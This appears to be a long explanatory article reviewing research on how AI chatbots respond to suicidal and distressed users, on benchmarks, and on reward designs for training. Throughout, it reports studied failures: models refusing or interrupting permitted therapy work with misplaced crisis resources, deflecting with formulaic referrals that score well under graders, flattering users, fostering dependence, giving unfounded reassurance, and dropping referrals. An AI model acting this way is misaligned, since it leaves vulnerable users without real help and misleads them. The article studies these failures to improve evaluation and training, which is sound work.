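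Even this is weak evidence of a trend, because the comparison covered only two versions of each model line, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash less than three weeks after 3.7. The researchers cannot say why the newer versions stopped referring users to other help sooner. Developers may have been responding to complaints about chatbots that insert crisis resources where they don't belong, such as in the middle of a therapy exercise. If the change continues, new chatbots will typically fail in a different way from OLMo, by continuing to talk with the user but no longer directing her to anyone else.

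### What the 35% in DistressBench measures

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) reports a figure that seems to contradict the finding that chatbots almost always refer users to help. Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests, ran 25 models through 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and set the criteria for a good reply to each conversation, by rewriting drafts that an AI model had produced from their notes. Three AI judges then marked the models' final replies against those criteria. When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one criterion about resources 35.3% of the time.

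A model could refer the user to help and still miss a criterion, so the 35% is not the share of conversations without a referral. For example, the model could tell the user to see a therapist when the clinician wanted the number of a crisis line, or give the number but leave out a safety step. Rein and colleagues looked closely at 200 of these conversations and found that the model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%.

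Only 5.5% of the sample of 200 offered no route at all. Since the sample came from the 35.3%, that is about 2% of all the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis. Given the sample size, the true figure could be between about 1% and just over 3%. This is compatible with Nepal's result, particularly as almost a quarter of the DistressBench users only hint at their distress.

Both studies also found that models sometimes drop a referral they made earlier. In about a fifth of the longer DistressBench conversations in the sample, the model had offered a way to get help but left it out of its final reply. The users had not necessarily declined it, so a model may drop a referral even when the user hasn't objected.

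DistressBench also shows that a test can miss a lot if it only checks whether a chatbot avoids harm. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful suggestions and 98.2% of those for avoiding moralising. It met 70.3% of the criteria on resources and only 46.0% of those on de-escalation, meaning practical steps to reduce the user's distress. A reply can be kind and harmless but leave the user unsure what to do next. The models did no better with users who were already acting on a plan than with users who were only thinking about suicide.

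One model, as its provider served it, returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user's distress escalated, but 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues think its safety filter was reacting to the wrong signal. A test that rewarded refusals would have counted each empty reply as a success.

The models' omissions do not seem to come mainly from a lack of ability. Rein and colleagues gave 22 of the models pairs of replies in which one reply met a criterion the model had failed. For 85% of the marks lost, the model did not prefer that reply when choosing without the criterion's wording, but could identify it when given the wording. Of the reasons the models gave about resources, 39% were arguments that leaving the resource out had been right. These arguments may sometimes be sound, since a clinician might also decide that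 a user who has just declined 988 needs something else first.

The scoring favors long replies. The leading model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, compared with 71.4% for the median model. But its typical reply was 747 words, more than twice the median of 320 and possibly more than someone in a crisis would read. Correcting for length moved it from first place to seventh. Rein and colleagues also found only weak evidence that a model's score matches a clinician's overall opinion of its reply.

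### How a supportive conversation goes wrong

People who favour a quick referral can find stronger support in tests of longer conversations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had an AI model play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or a fear of abandonment. Each user also wanted something from the chatbot, such as agreement, reassurance, closeness or permission to take a risk. The researchers ran 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots, and another AI model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

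The scores rose as the conversations went on, fastest with mania and psychosis and more slowly with depression. Much of the trouble came from behaviour that is usually helpful. Reassurance can calm most people, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may come to need more and more of it. Warmth can make a user who fears abandonment more reliant on the chatbot. When depressed users romanticised their suffering, the chatbots moved towards enabling self-harm. A healthy simulated user who made the same kinds of request got less worrying replies.

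Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely avoided the decline, averaging 1.02, close to the lowest and best possible score. The next best model, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are now out of date.

Weilnhammer and colleagues then tested whether a chatbot could recover. In about 500 conversations, they replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more on a ten-point scale with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies scored 0.41 points lower on average than in the unchanged version, with no sign that the benefit was fading. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a chatbot can correct its course without leaving the conversation.

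Chatbots can also make promises they can't keep. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, all older models, with 50 simulated patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. Some patients followed a fixed plan, while others adapted to each reply and pressed on any weakness. The models crossed a boundary in about 87% of conversations with fixed-plan patients and 88% with adaptive ones, but they did so much sooner with the adaptive patients, after an average of 4.64 turns instead of 9.21.

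About half of these breaches were absolute reassurance, such as telling a patient that they would definitely be fine. Others included taking on the role of a professional and encouraging the patient to depend on the chatbot. Approval of self-harm was rare, so the high totals don't mean that nearly nine in ten conversations became dangerous in the way people usually fear. Still, if a chatbot tells a suicidal user that she will certainly be all right, which it can't know, she has less reason to tell anyone else.

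Cheng and colleagues conclude that when a chatbot detects a risk of self-harm, it should calm the user, change the subject and provide human support as soon as possible, rather than keep chatting or try to persuade her. This is almost the opposite of what critics of deflection want. But they did not test a chatbot that changed the subject, so they can't say whether users would be safer with one. Their findings do give a good reason to stop chatbots from making promises, but a chatbot can ask a user whether she is safe and help her write to her sister without promising her anything.

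Longer tests are rarer. Rein and colleagues also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, misbehave, and succeeded in 18. Most often, in 15 conversations, the model went along too readily with whatever the user said. In 10, it encouraged emotional dependence. These were deliberate attacks on a single small model, but many of the failures resemble those in the shorter tests.

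The company mpathic used a clinician-led test, mPACT, and found a milder version of the problem. According to GeekWire, leading models generally avoided harmful replies and often recognised distress, but consistently fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a real crisis. A model can therefore do too little in one conversation and too much in another, and making it more cautious could help with the second problem but worsen the first.

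Clinicians often disagree about which replies are bad. In Weilnhammer's study, 27 doctors rated a sample of single replies, and the correlation between two doctors' ratings was only 0.41. The AI judge agreed slightly better with individual doctors, at 0.49. Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to rate the safety of every reply in a set of conversations, but dropped those ratings because the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance. The same clinicians agreed much more when they had specific criteria to check, such as whether the reply gave a crisis line.

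### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users never call a crisis line or close the app in irritation, so tests with them can't show how many real users do either. The case for or against persistence depends on those numbers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users decline a crisis line. One chatbot repeats the phone number in every reply. Eighty of its users eventually call, and 400 leave after the third mention. Another chatbot asks what is wrong, helps for a while and brings up the crisis line again later. It persuades 120 users to call, and 100 leave. In Nepal's audit, where the user can neither call nor leave, the first chatbot would score ten and the second could score zero. The audit would give the same scores even if more users called and fewer left with the first chatbot than with the second.

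In a scripted test, a chatbot also gains nothing by asking a good question. If it asked Nepal's scripted user what made calling so hard, the user would reply with the next line on the list regardless. A real person might mention a bad experience in hospital, and the chatbot could then suggest something else. The DistressBench users have fixed lines too. The researchers checked in a sample that those lines still made sense after different models' replies, but a real person may still have reacted differently.

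Simulations run by an AI model are more flexible, but the simulated users can be more adversarial than real ones. Weilnhammer's were instructed to provoke a failure, and Cheng's adaptive patients looked for weak points. Few real users try to do this, although some may do it unintentionally when they are desperate. The University of Oxford, where several of the researchers work, warns that the results do not estimate how often worrying exchanges occur in ordinary use. In Cheng's study, one model, GPT-5.2, wrote the patients' profiles, played the patients and judged the replies, so any bias in how it represented patients could have affected every stage.

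The doctors in Weilnhammer's study rated the simulated messages 4.15 out of 5 for believability on average. But they saw only one message and one reply at a time, so their ratings don't show whether the conversations as a whole developed realistically. The simulated users were also not copies of actual patients, and nobody has shown that they respond to a referral as patients would.

Ten exchanges are few compared with the months of conversation described in the lawsuits. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for Weilnhammer's study pointed out that some users in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. The reviewer also noted that apps can remember earlier chats and adapt to the user, but the tested versions did not. A chatbot that has talked with the woman for six months may respond to her disclosure quite differently from one she started using a minute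 ago, and its reply may affect her more.

The format of a test can cause the failure being measured. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of about half of medical emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the study made the chatbot choose from four lettered answers and did not let it ask clarifying questions. Tests of crisis conversations are usually more natural, but they have quirks of their own, such as a user who declines help ten times in a row without ever giving a reason that addresses what the chatbot said.

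Simulated users are still a good way to find out what a chatbot will write, and they let researchers study dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Researchers would need evidence from real conversations to learn what users do next, and companies are in the best position to collect some of it. Google, for example, could presumably count how many users contact a hotline through its crisis panel after the first referral and how many only after the fifth.

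## How safety training can produce deflection

A model can learn to deflect suicidal users even if its developer doesn't intend it. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores several of the model's replies to the same message, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a kind sentence and a phone number reliably score well, the model will tend to produce them whether or not they help the user.

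### Why a hotline number scores well

Anthropic ran into an early version of this problem. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that recommended therapy or other professional help whenever users expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the models too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score. To give that reply, a model only has to recognise a risky message, which is easier than learning how to help.

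The training data made this worse. Anthropic had asked workers to pick the more harmful of two replies, so the models learned what to avoid but not how to respond skillfully. The researchers wanted the models to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what was wrong with a request and trying to talk the person out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

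Human graders may also favour a referral that is no use to the user. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an OpenAI experiment in which some annotators preferred replies to self-harm requests that gave a US hotline number, although it would not have helped people in other countries. In the method they developed instead, an AI grader answers narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology or judgmental language, and the answers feed into the reward. Narrow questions make the grading more accurate, but they also favour whatever is easy to check. A grader can spot a phone number at once, whereas it takes clinical skill to judge whether a question suited a particular user. (OpenAI's rules did ask for more than a number. Replies about self-harm had to acknowledge the user's emotional state.)

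The table shows three possible replies to the woman with the landlord's letter. An invented grader gives one point for a referral and one for containing no harmful content.

| Reply (all scores invented) | Referral | No harmful content | Score | Asks if she is safe (not scored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare referral | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Skilled conversation with a referral | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Skilled conversation, with the referral left for the next message | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

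The bare referral and the skilled conversation get the same score, so the reward doesn't teach the model to prefer the conversation, which is the better reply. A heavy penalty for harmful content then favors the referral. Suppose a harmless reply of either kind scores 2 points and a harmful one scores minus 20. If one in 50 attempts at skilled conversation is harmful, but only one in 1,000 bare referrals, the conversation averages 1.56 points and the referral 1.98, so the model learns to give the referral. One extra point for asking whether the user is safe would raise the conversation's average to 2.54.

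A heavy penalty for harmful answers is reasonable, but training doesn't penalize the model for leaving the user without help, much as a company faces little legal risk for doing so.

Developers publish only part of their grading criteria, so outsiders can't tell how closely any current reward resembles this example, but some published tests resemble it. In the scoring guide for *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (2024), one item rates a reply "safe" if it withholds dangerous information and refers the user to support, without scoring the quality of that support. On three other items about suicide and self-harm, a reply that withholds the information but does not overtly refuse can count as only "borderline".

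### Graders that overlook missing help

In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested whether graders notice what a reply leaves out. The benchmark has 60 medical scenarios, 11 of them mental health crises, and scores replies separately for harmful content and for missing help. An AI judge found no harm from missing help in 477 (86.6%) of the 551 replies where a more detailed AI evaluation had found such harm.

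The problem was partly due to the scoring rules, under which a refusal that directed the user to usable help could score no worse than 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two doctors who applied the same rules agreed with the AI judge at least about as well as they agreed with each other, so replacing the judge with doctors would probably not have solved the problem. However, the more detailed evaluation came from Claude Opus 4.6, itself one of the tested models, and doctors had checked very few of the same replies. If that evaluation was too strict, which is possible, the judge missed less than the 86.6% suggests.

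Users also can't easily notice when help is missing. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) calls omission a "silent" failure and recommends treating it as a primary safety outcome in mental health tests. Users can sometimes check false information, but the woman in the example may not know that a good listener would have asked whether she was safe.

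### What happens after the scored reply

In the OpenAI experiments, each training prompt was a conversation ending with a user message, and the grader scored the model's next reply. If that reply is only a referral, its score stays the same whether the woman answers that she won't ring a stranger or closes the app. A question also earns nothing extra for leading her to say how much danger she is in.

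A developer could add her answer to the training data as a new prompt. But if the grader still checks only that the reply includes a referral and no harmful content, the model can get the top score by giving the number again. In principle, this could produce a chatbot like Gemini 3.7 Flash, which repeated its referral almost every time Nepal's simulated user declined it. Google has not published enough about its training to show whether this happened.

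Safety tests often have the same limitation. Tang and colleagues point out that refusal benchmarks usually consist of single-turn examples and measure whether the model refused the right requests. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests AI counselling over several turns, found that static benchmarks miss harms that emerge and escalate during the conversation. A reply that is acceptable by itself can do harm when repeated. Nahar and colleagues suggest that users may take an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as a sign of incompetence.

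Single-turn scoring is common partly because it is practical. Graders can compare several replies to the same message, and the developer doesn't have to guess what the user would have said next. Scoring a whole conversation requires either real users, whom a bad reply could hurt, or simulated ones, which may not behave like people in a crisis.

### What over-refusal benchmarks count

Developers test for excessive caution with over-refusal benchmarks, which measure how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that may sound dangerous. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the well-known example of early models that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer because of the word.

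*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models now do well on the older benchmarks. But these benchmarks are a poor measure of deflection. The woman asked only to talk, and a benchmark might not count sympathy and a phone number as a refusal, because the chatbot never stated one. If she had asked for dangerous information, refusing would have been correct, but the benchmark would give the same mark to a refusal that ended the conversation and one that began a careful discussion. Gringras adds that over-refusal scores count refusing to tell a joke the same as refusing to assess a patient in an emergency.

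*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) studied how models word their refusals and found that, on average, 90% were explicit. Only 3% began with an explanation that delayed the "no", and none of the models used hedges to soften it. People usually soften refusals in these ways, but refusal rates do not measure whether models do. However, one of Tang's interviewees preferred a plain refusal to a disguised one.

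Some benchmarks count refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can make the count too high or too low. In the *Door-in-the-Face* tests, this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when a judge assessed the replies, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. For Claude Opus 5, the method gave 7.0%, compared with the judge's 11.5%, because the model worded its refusals more conversationally.

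A refusal may also come from outside the model. On one difficult benchmark of harmless prompts, a separate classifier blocked Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit to distinguish formulaic from supportive refusals when users are in distress. It predicts that generic training will produce mostly formulaic refusals, but it has no results yet. Under its definition, a supportive refusal only has to acknowledge the user's emotions and give a referral, so a reply could qualify without asking the user anything.

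### Models that interrupt therapy exercises

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that safety training causes this kind of harm. The researchers tested four models on exercises from two treatments, and three other AI models scored the replies.

The first treatment was Prolonged Exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. The client describes a traumatic memory in detail, often as though it were happening now, and stays with the distress long enough to learn that it is bearable. A therapist who interrupts to comfort the client or direct attention back to the room can reinforce the habit of avoiding the memory. The second was cognitive restructuring, an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy in which the therapist questions an unhelpful thought and helps the client find a more balanced one.

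The researchers gave the models 250 moments from synthetic exposure sessions. Nearly all the replies acknowledged the client's distress, but many interrupted the exercise with reassurance, breathing techniques or crisis resources. When a client recalled a hostage situation, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite responded as if it were still happening. The table gives the average score for therapeutic appropriateness, where 1 is best, and the number of cases where a judge flagged misplaced crisis resources.

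| Model | Distress (57 scenarios) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) | Misplaced crisis resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 139 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 50 |

The study's totals suggest that the 274 cases of misplaced resources are individual judges' flags rather than separate replies, so a single reply could count up to three times.

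The steep fall at imminent risk is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on only six scenarios. An AI model chose the risk labels, and at least one of the six, the hostage memory, was not a current emergency. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* also gives conflicting scores for these scenarios, including both 0.72 and 0.33 for Sonnet. The decline from distress to near crisis is easier to trust because it is based on many more scenarios.

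The judges often disagreed about what was appropriate. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90, apparently because Opus judged the replies as exposure therapy and GPT-5.4 judged them as ordinary support. No human clinician checked the scores.

All four models scored well on the 146 cognitive exercises, between 0.93 and 0.96 overall. The researchers then took exercises about everyday matters like sleep or housework and made 29 harder versions by adding statements such as that the client had thoughts of self-harm. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell to 0.74, partly because it left some exercises unfinished. Sonnet's score fell to 0.84. It usually completed the exercise, but the judges marked it down for adding a safety check.

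That penalty is hard to defend, because a careful therapist would probably ask about thoughts of self-harm if a client mentioned them during an exercise about housework. Sonnet acknowledged the disclosure, did the exercise and then checked on the client's safety, which is close to staying engaged safely. Qwen and Gemini scored 0.95, though the judges found no safety content in their replies. A developer who used this score as a reward could train a model to ignore such disclosures.

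### Whether safety training was the cause

Suhas and colleagues attribute the interruptions to safety training, but they tested four finished models and did not compare any model before and after that training. Several other explanations also fit their results.

The instructions may have mattered more than the training. For the cognitive exercises, the researchers told the models to stay in the therapist's role and not to insert crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger. Qwen and Gemini, which had most often inserted such resources inappropriately in the exposure scenarios, then inserted none. The researchers describe no such instruction for the exposure scenarios. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a system prompt could prevent much of the problem without retraining.

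General training could also produce this behaviour. Breathing exercises and reassurance are common advice for frightened people, and a model could learn to offer them from ordinary text or from graders who like comforting replies. A weaker model might also deflect because it fails to recognise that the client is recalling a memory. Sonnet also had safety training but offered crisis resources inappropriately in only two cases, so safety training does not always cause the problem.

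Some of the caution would be right in an ordinary chatbot. If someone describes an assault in the present tense, the chatbot can't confirm that a therapist is supervising or that the assault is over. Wrongly interrupting a therapy exercise may set back the person's treatment, but treating a real attack as a memory could leave them in danger. The chatbot could often find out whether it is an exercise or a real attack by asking. In a product built for supervised therapy, the developer could supply this context and would have much less excuse for the interruptions.

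*IatroBench* offers some evidence that models withhold help they can give. Gringras wrote 22 pairs of medical scenarios, each with one version from a patient and one from a doctor. All five models in the main comparison left out more when replying to the patient. The average gap was 0.38 points on the four-point scale, or 0.22 according to the separate AI judge. This suggests that the models could often have given patients the missing information, but the paired questions also differed in wording and clinical detail, and a doctor can use some information more safely than a patient. Gringras also ranked the models in advance by how much safety training they seemed to have had. The ranking did not predict the gap, although with only five models the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

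### Experiments that change the training

A better test would change only a model's training. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, came close to this by comparing three successive stages of OLMo-2 7B: the original model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained further on pairs of better and worse replies. OLMo-2 7B is a smaller relative of the model that became less inviting as Judd's fictional clients disclosed more.

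Graders judged whether replies offered comfort in place of practical help, as when a user who has just lost their job asks what to do first and gets only reassurance. They imagined deleting the supportive sentences and judged whether a useful answer remained. In scenarios that combined distress with a practical obstacle, comfort replaced help in 52.3% of the original model's replies. The figure was the same after training on example answers and fell to 13.8% after training on preferences.

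Later training reduced a related failure, which is evidence against the idea that preference training always makes models less useful to distressed people. But this does not show that the training reduces deflection, because Ariel and Laban's rules count directing a user to appropriate help as useful content, so a bare crisis referral could pass. The preference training also covered much more than safety.

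The same benchmark also tests conversations in which users want only empathy, which is closer to the woman's request. Models sometimes responded with unwanted problem-solving, and the worst of the 18 tested did so in 41.9% of replies. The leading models did this less often but still did it, and larger open models did it nearly as often as small ones. A model trained to be practical could therefore still offer solutions to someone who wants to talk.

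Mu and colleagues provide clearer evidence that training data can cause excessive refusal. In their first attempt at training on human comparisons, the model refused every safe request in the evaluation set and got a perfect safety score. Safety examples made up only about 1% of the comparison data, but they distorted the model's behaviour because too few of them showed annotators ranking a refusal of a safe request as bad. After the researchers added more of these examples, a newly trained model no longer refused everything.

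They also improved how the model refused. At first, the training included about one self-harm request for every four prompts the model should simply answer, and its replies to self-harm requests were poor. Raising the ratio to about one to one improved the style of these refusals without harming other measures of safety. The experiment concerned requests for dangerous information, not disclosures like the woman's, but it shows that a developer can train how a model refuses separately from whether it refuses.

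In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn against teaching Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the user. They worry that Claude would come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. They offer this as their current understanding and cite no experiment to support it. If they are right, such a rule could make a model defensive on other subjects too.

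None of this is an argument for removing safety training. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which tested several models on messages from people in mental health crises, found that Grok 4, a model it describes as having minimal alignment safeguards, performed poorly. That comparison can't isolate the effect of training either, because the models differed in many other ways. But there is no particular reason to expect a model with fewer safeguards to ask a suicidal user the right questions, and it may be more likely to give her dangerous information.

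## Training objectives that reward staying engaged safely

If a model learns to deflect because training rewards it for giving out a phone number, a different reward might teach it to respond better. Several teams have tried to design one since 2025. Most have tested the results on simulated users or single messages, so it is still unclear whether any of these methods would help someone who is suicidal.

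### Safe completions

OpenAI's older safety training taught its models to answer acceptable requests in full and refuse unacceptable ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method that replaced it for GPT-5. In the paper's example, two questions ask for the same details about igniting a firework compound. An older model, o3, answered the neutrally worded question in full but flatly refused the blunter one.

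The new method scores what the model writes instead of what the user seems to want. In the first stage, the model sees a request alongside OpenAI's written policy, reasons about the policy and answers. OpenAI discards the unsafe answers and trains the model on the rest with the policy text removed, so the model has to learn the policy. It learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and an alternative.

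The second stage is reinforcement learning. One grader scores the reply's safety and another its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A dangerous answer therefore earns nothing, however useful it is. A reply can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or serves the user's wellbeing in some other way. To use invented scores, a bare refusal with a safety of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.1 earns 0.1, while an equally safe refusal that offers something useful might earn 0.6. The older approach did not reward this difference.

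Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Those two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also trained two models that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers judged 90% of replies safe from the model trained with the new method, compared with 87% from the model trained with the old one. They found the new-method model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old-method model more helpful in 30%.

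This is good evidence that a model can refuse more usefully without becoming less safe, but the results cover illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive personal information, with no separate figures for self-harm. The graders still receive only the prompt and the final reply. Under the policy on illicit behaviour, the model should disengage politely from anyone who states a clear intent to cause harm. That may be right for someone planning an attack, but OpenAI's guidance for suicidal users is the opposite. A model that confused the two cases would leave a suicidal user when she was in most danger.

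Later academic work has mostly kept the same aim. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes so that the model still refuses but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### Teaching a kinder refusal

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, based their refusals on methods that laypeople use in a crisis, such as psychological first aid. Each reply declines warmly, suggests a calming or practical step, gives outside resources and ends with supportive words. Their dataset pairs 8,019 risky messages with such replies. Of these messages, 2,578 concern suicide or self-harm, and the rest concern violence, weapons, drugs and sexual crimes.

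The researchers tried two ways of getting an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to reply like this: a detailed system prompt and fine-tuning (further training on the example pairs). An AI grader then scored the replies to 500 messages.

| Version of the model | Refused | Gave outside resources | Relevance (out of 5) | Overall (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 90.6% | 64.8% | 3.90 | 71.85 |
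| PsychoSafe prompt | 96.0% | 95.2% | 4.52 | 92.03 |
| Fine-tuned, generic prompt | 100.0% | 99.8% | 3.37 | 82.7 |

Fine-tuning made refusals and referrals almost perfect but made the replies less relevant. The model often deflected with a generic crisis template, treated some factual questions as emergencies, and responded to some victims of violence as if they were planning it. This is probably because the 8,019 training pairs contain only 14 different hand-written replies, each matched to hundreds of messages. A model trained on them learns the form of a supportive reply but has little chance to learn how to fit it to a person.

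The system prompt did better on every measure except the refusal and referral rates. But on a separate test of harmless messages that sound dangerous, it raised the share the model refused from 12.4% to 24.0%.

The grader also rewards refusing, which is one of its four equally weighted criteria. A chatbot that simply talked to the woman with the landlord's letter, who has asked for nothing dangerous, would lose a quarter of the marks. No criterion specifically requires the chatbot to ask whether she is safe. Barmina and colleagues tested only single messages, and they say it would take a study of real people, with proper safeguards, to find out whether such refusals help users.

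### Grading whole conversations

A grader that reads the whole conversation can reward a question for what it draws out three messages later. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to teach cognitive behavioural therapy to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model held ten-turn conversations with simulated patients. An AI grader scored each conversation on nine therapy skills, then deducted points for four kinds of safety failure, including failure to address a crisis.

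Clinicians who did not know which version they were rating gave the model an average skill score of 0.15 before training and 0.57 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The share of conversations in which the model failed to address a crisis fell from about half to a fifth. With only 20 conversations per version, chance could explain this last change.

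The safety deduction was small. Each skill could add up to 1 point and each safety failure subtracted 0.1, so a model could make up for ignoring a crisis by improving one skill by less than a point on the clinicians' seven-point scale. Still, the failure rate according to the AI grader was 0.13 with the deduction and 0.43 when the researchers removed it.

In the largest experiment of this kind, Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct a first psychiatric interview (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*). The simulated patients hold back important facts, including suicidal thoughts, until the chatbot earns some trust or asks the right question. After each message, the simulator updates the patient's mood and honesty. The reward gives up to 3 points for clinical quality and deducts points for errors,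 such as 2 for missing a warning sign and 1.5 for underrating the urgency.

The researchers then tested the model on 256 difficult simulated patients. It failed to direct patients to urgent care when they needed it in 30.5% of cases before training and 12.9% after. In a separate test, psychiatrists played the patients, and other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had written them. The trained model received the higher score in 76.7% of 60 matched pairs.

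An error rate of about one in eight is still far too high for a chatbot that works alone, even on cases designed to make it fail. Most of these failures involved patients who hid a crisis behind an ordinary physical complaint. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that an output filter can't fix this, because it can block a dangerous sentence but has nothing to block when the chatbot never asks about safety. They want separate safeguards, such as a checklist that prevents the interview from ending until the chatbot has covered safety.

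The training had less effect on the relationship between the model and the patient. Psychiatrists who read the transcripts saw no reliable improvement in how well the model fostered it. The psychiatrists who played patients often thought the standard questionnaire on therapeutic alliance did not apply to a single interview. When they did fill it in, they scored the two versions of the model about the same.

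### Rewarding rapport can cost progress

Other researchers have made the chatbot's relationship with the user the training target. *RLVER* (2025) bases the reward on the simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation, scored out of 100. This encourages a chatbot to be kind but doesn't directly encourage it to involve anyone else. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) adds a second reward for moving through the stages of counselling, and gives a larger reward for progress that comes when the client is feeling better.

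Developers can also train on clinicians' preferences between replies. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two psychotherapists checked 200 such preferences and agreed on 174. Clinicians in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on every dimension they rated. Training on preferences can improve individual replies, but a preferred reply can still begin a conversation that doesn't help the user.

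*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) examines moments in motivational interviewing when a client argues against changing, for instance by saying their drinking is normal. A counsellor can fail by arguing with the client or by giving up on the subject. The researchers trained three open models on pairs of replies in which the worse reply was always the argumentative one. Another AI model then compared each trained model's replies with those of the original version. A score of 0.50 would mean no change.

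After training, all three models became less likely to stay focused on the client's goal, with scores between 0.38 and 0.40. Only two became better at respecting the client's position. In one case, the original model had told a client that five or six beers in an evening could still be binge drinking. The trained model said the client had made a good point and did not pursue the matter.

If a developer trains a chatbot only by penalising it for pestering suicidal users about crisis lines, the chatbot could also learn to give up on getting them help. Newer chatbots that drop a referral as soon as the user declines it may have learned this way, although nobody outside the companies knows. The reward therefore needs a separate term for progress towards help, so that the model can't earn the full reward just by being agreeable.

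Chen and colleagues also tried instructing one of the models to handle resistance well. Its score for respecting the client rose to 0.81, much higher than training achieved, with no statistically significant loss of persistence. As with PsychoSafe, a good prompt did better than training on a narrow set of examples, but a prompt protects users only in products that include it.

### A worked example

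The following illustrative reward uses invented numbers. A grader reads the whole conversation, including the user's messages. If the chatbot gave dangerous help at any point, the conversation scores −5. Otherwise the score is U + B − D, where each letter is a mark between 0 and 1.

U measures whether the chatbot responded to what the user wrote, asked directly about suicide and followed up on the answer. B measures progress towards human help. Giving a phone number raises B a little, and helping the user write to her sister raises it much more. D measures how far the chatbot encouraged dependence, for example by presenting itself as the only one who understands her.

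| Conversation (all numbers invented) | U | B | D | Score | Score without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare referral | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Warm talk that drops the referral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Staying engaged safely | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

With all three terms, staying engaged safely scores highest by a wide margin, and the bare referral scores higher than the warm talk. If the developer leaves out D, the warm talk scores twice as high as the bare referral, even though it leaves the user with nobody but the chatbot.

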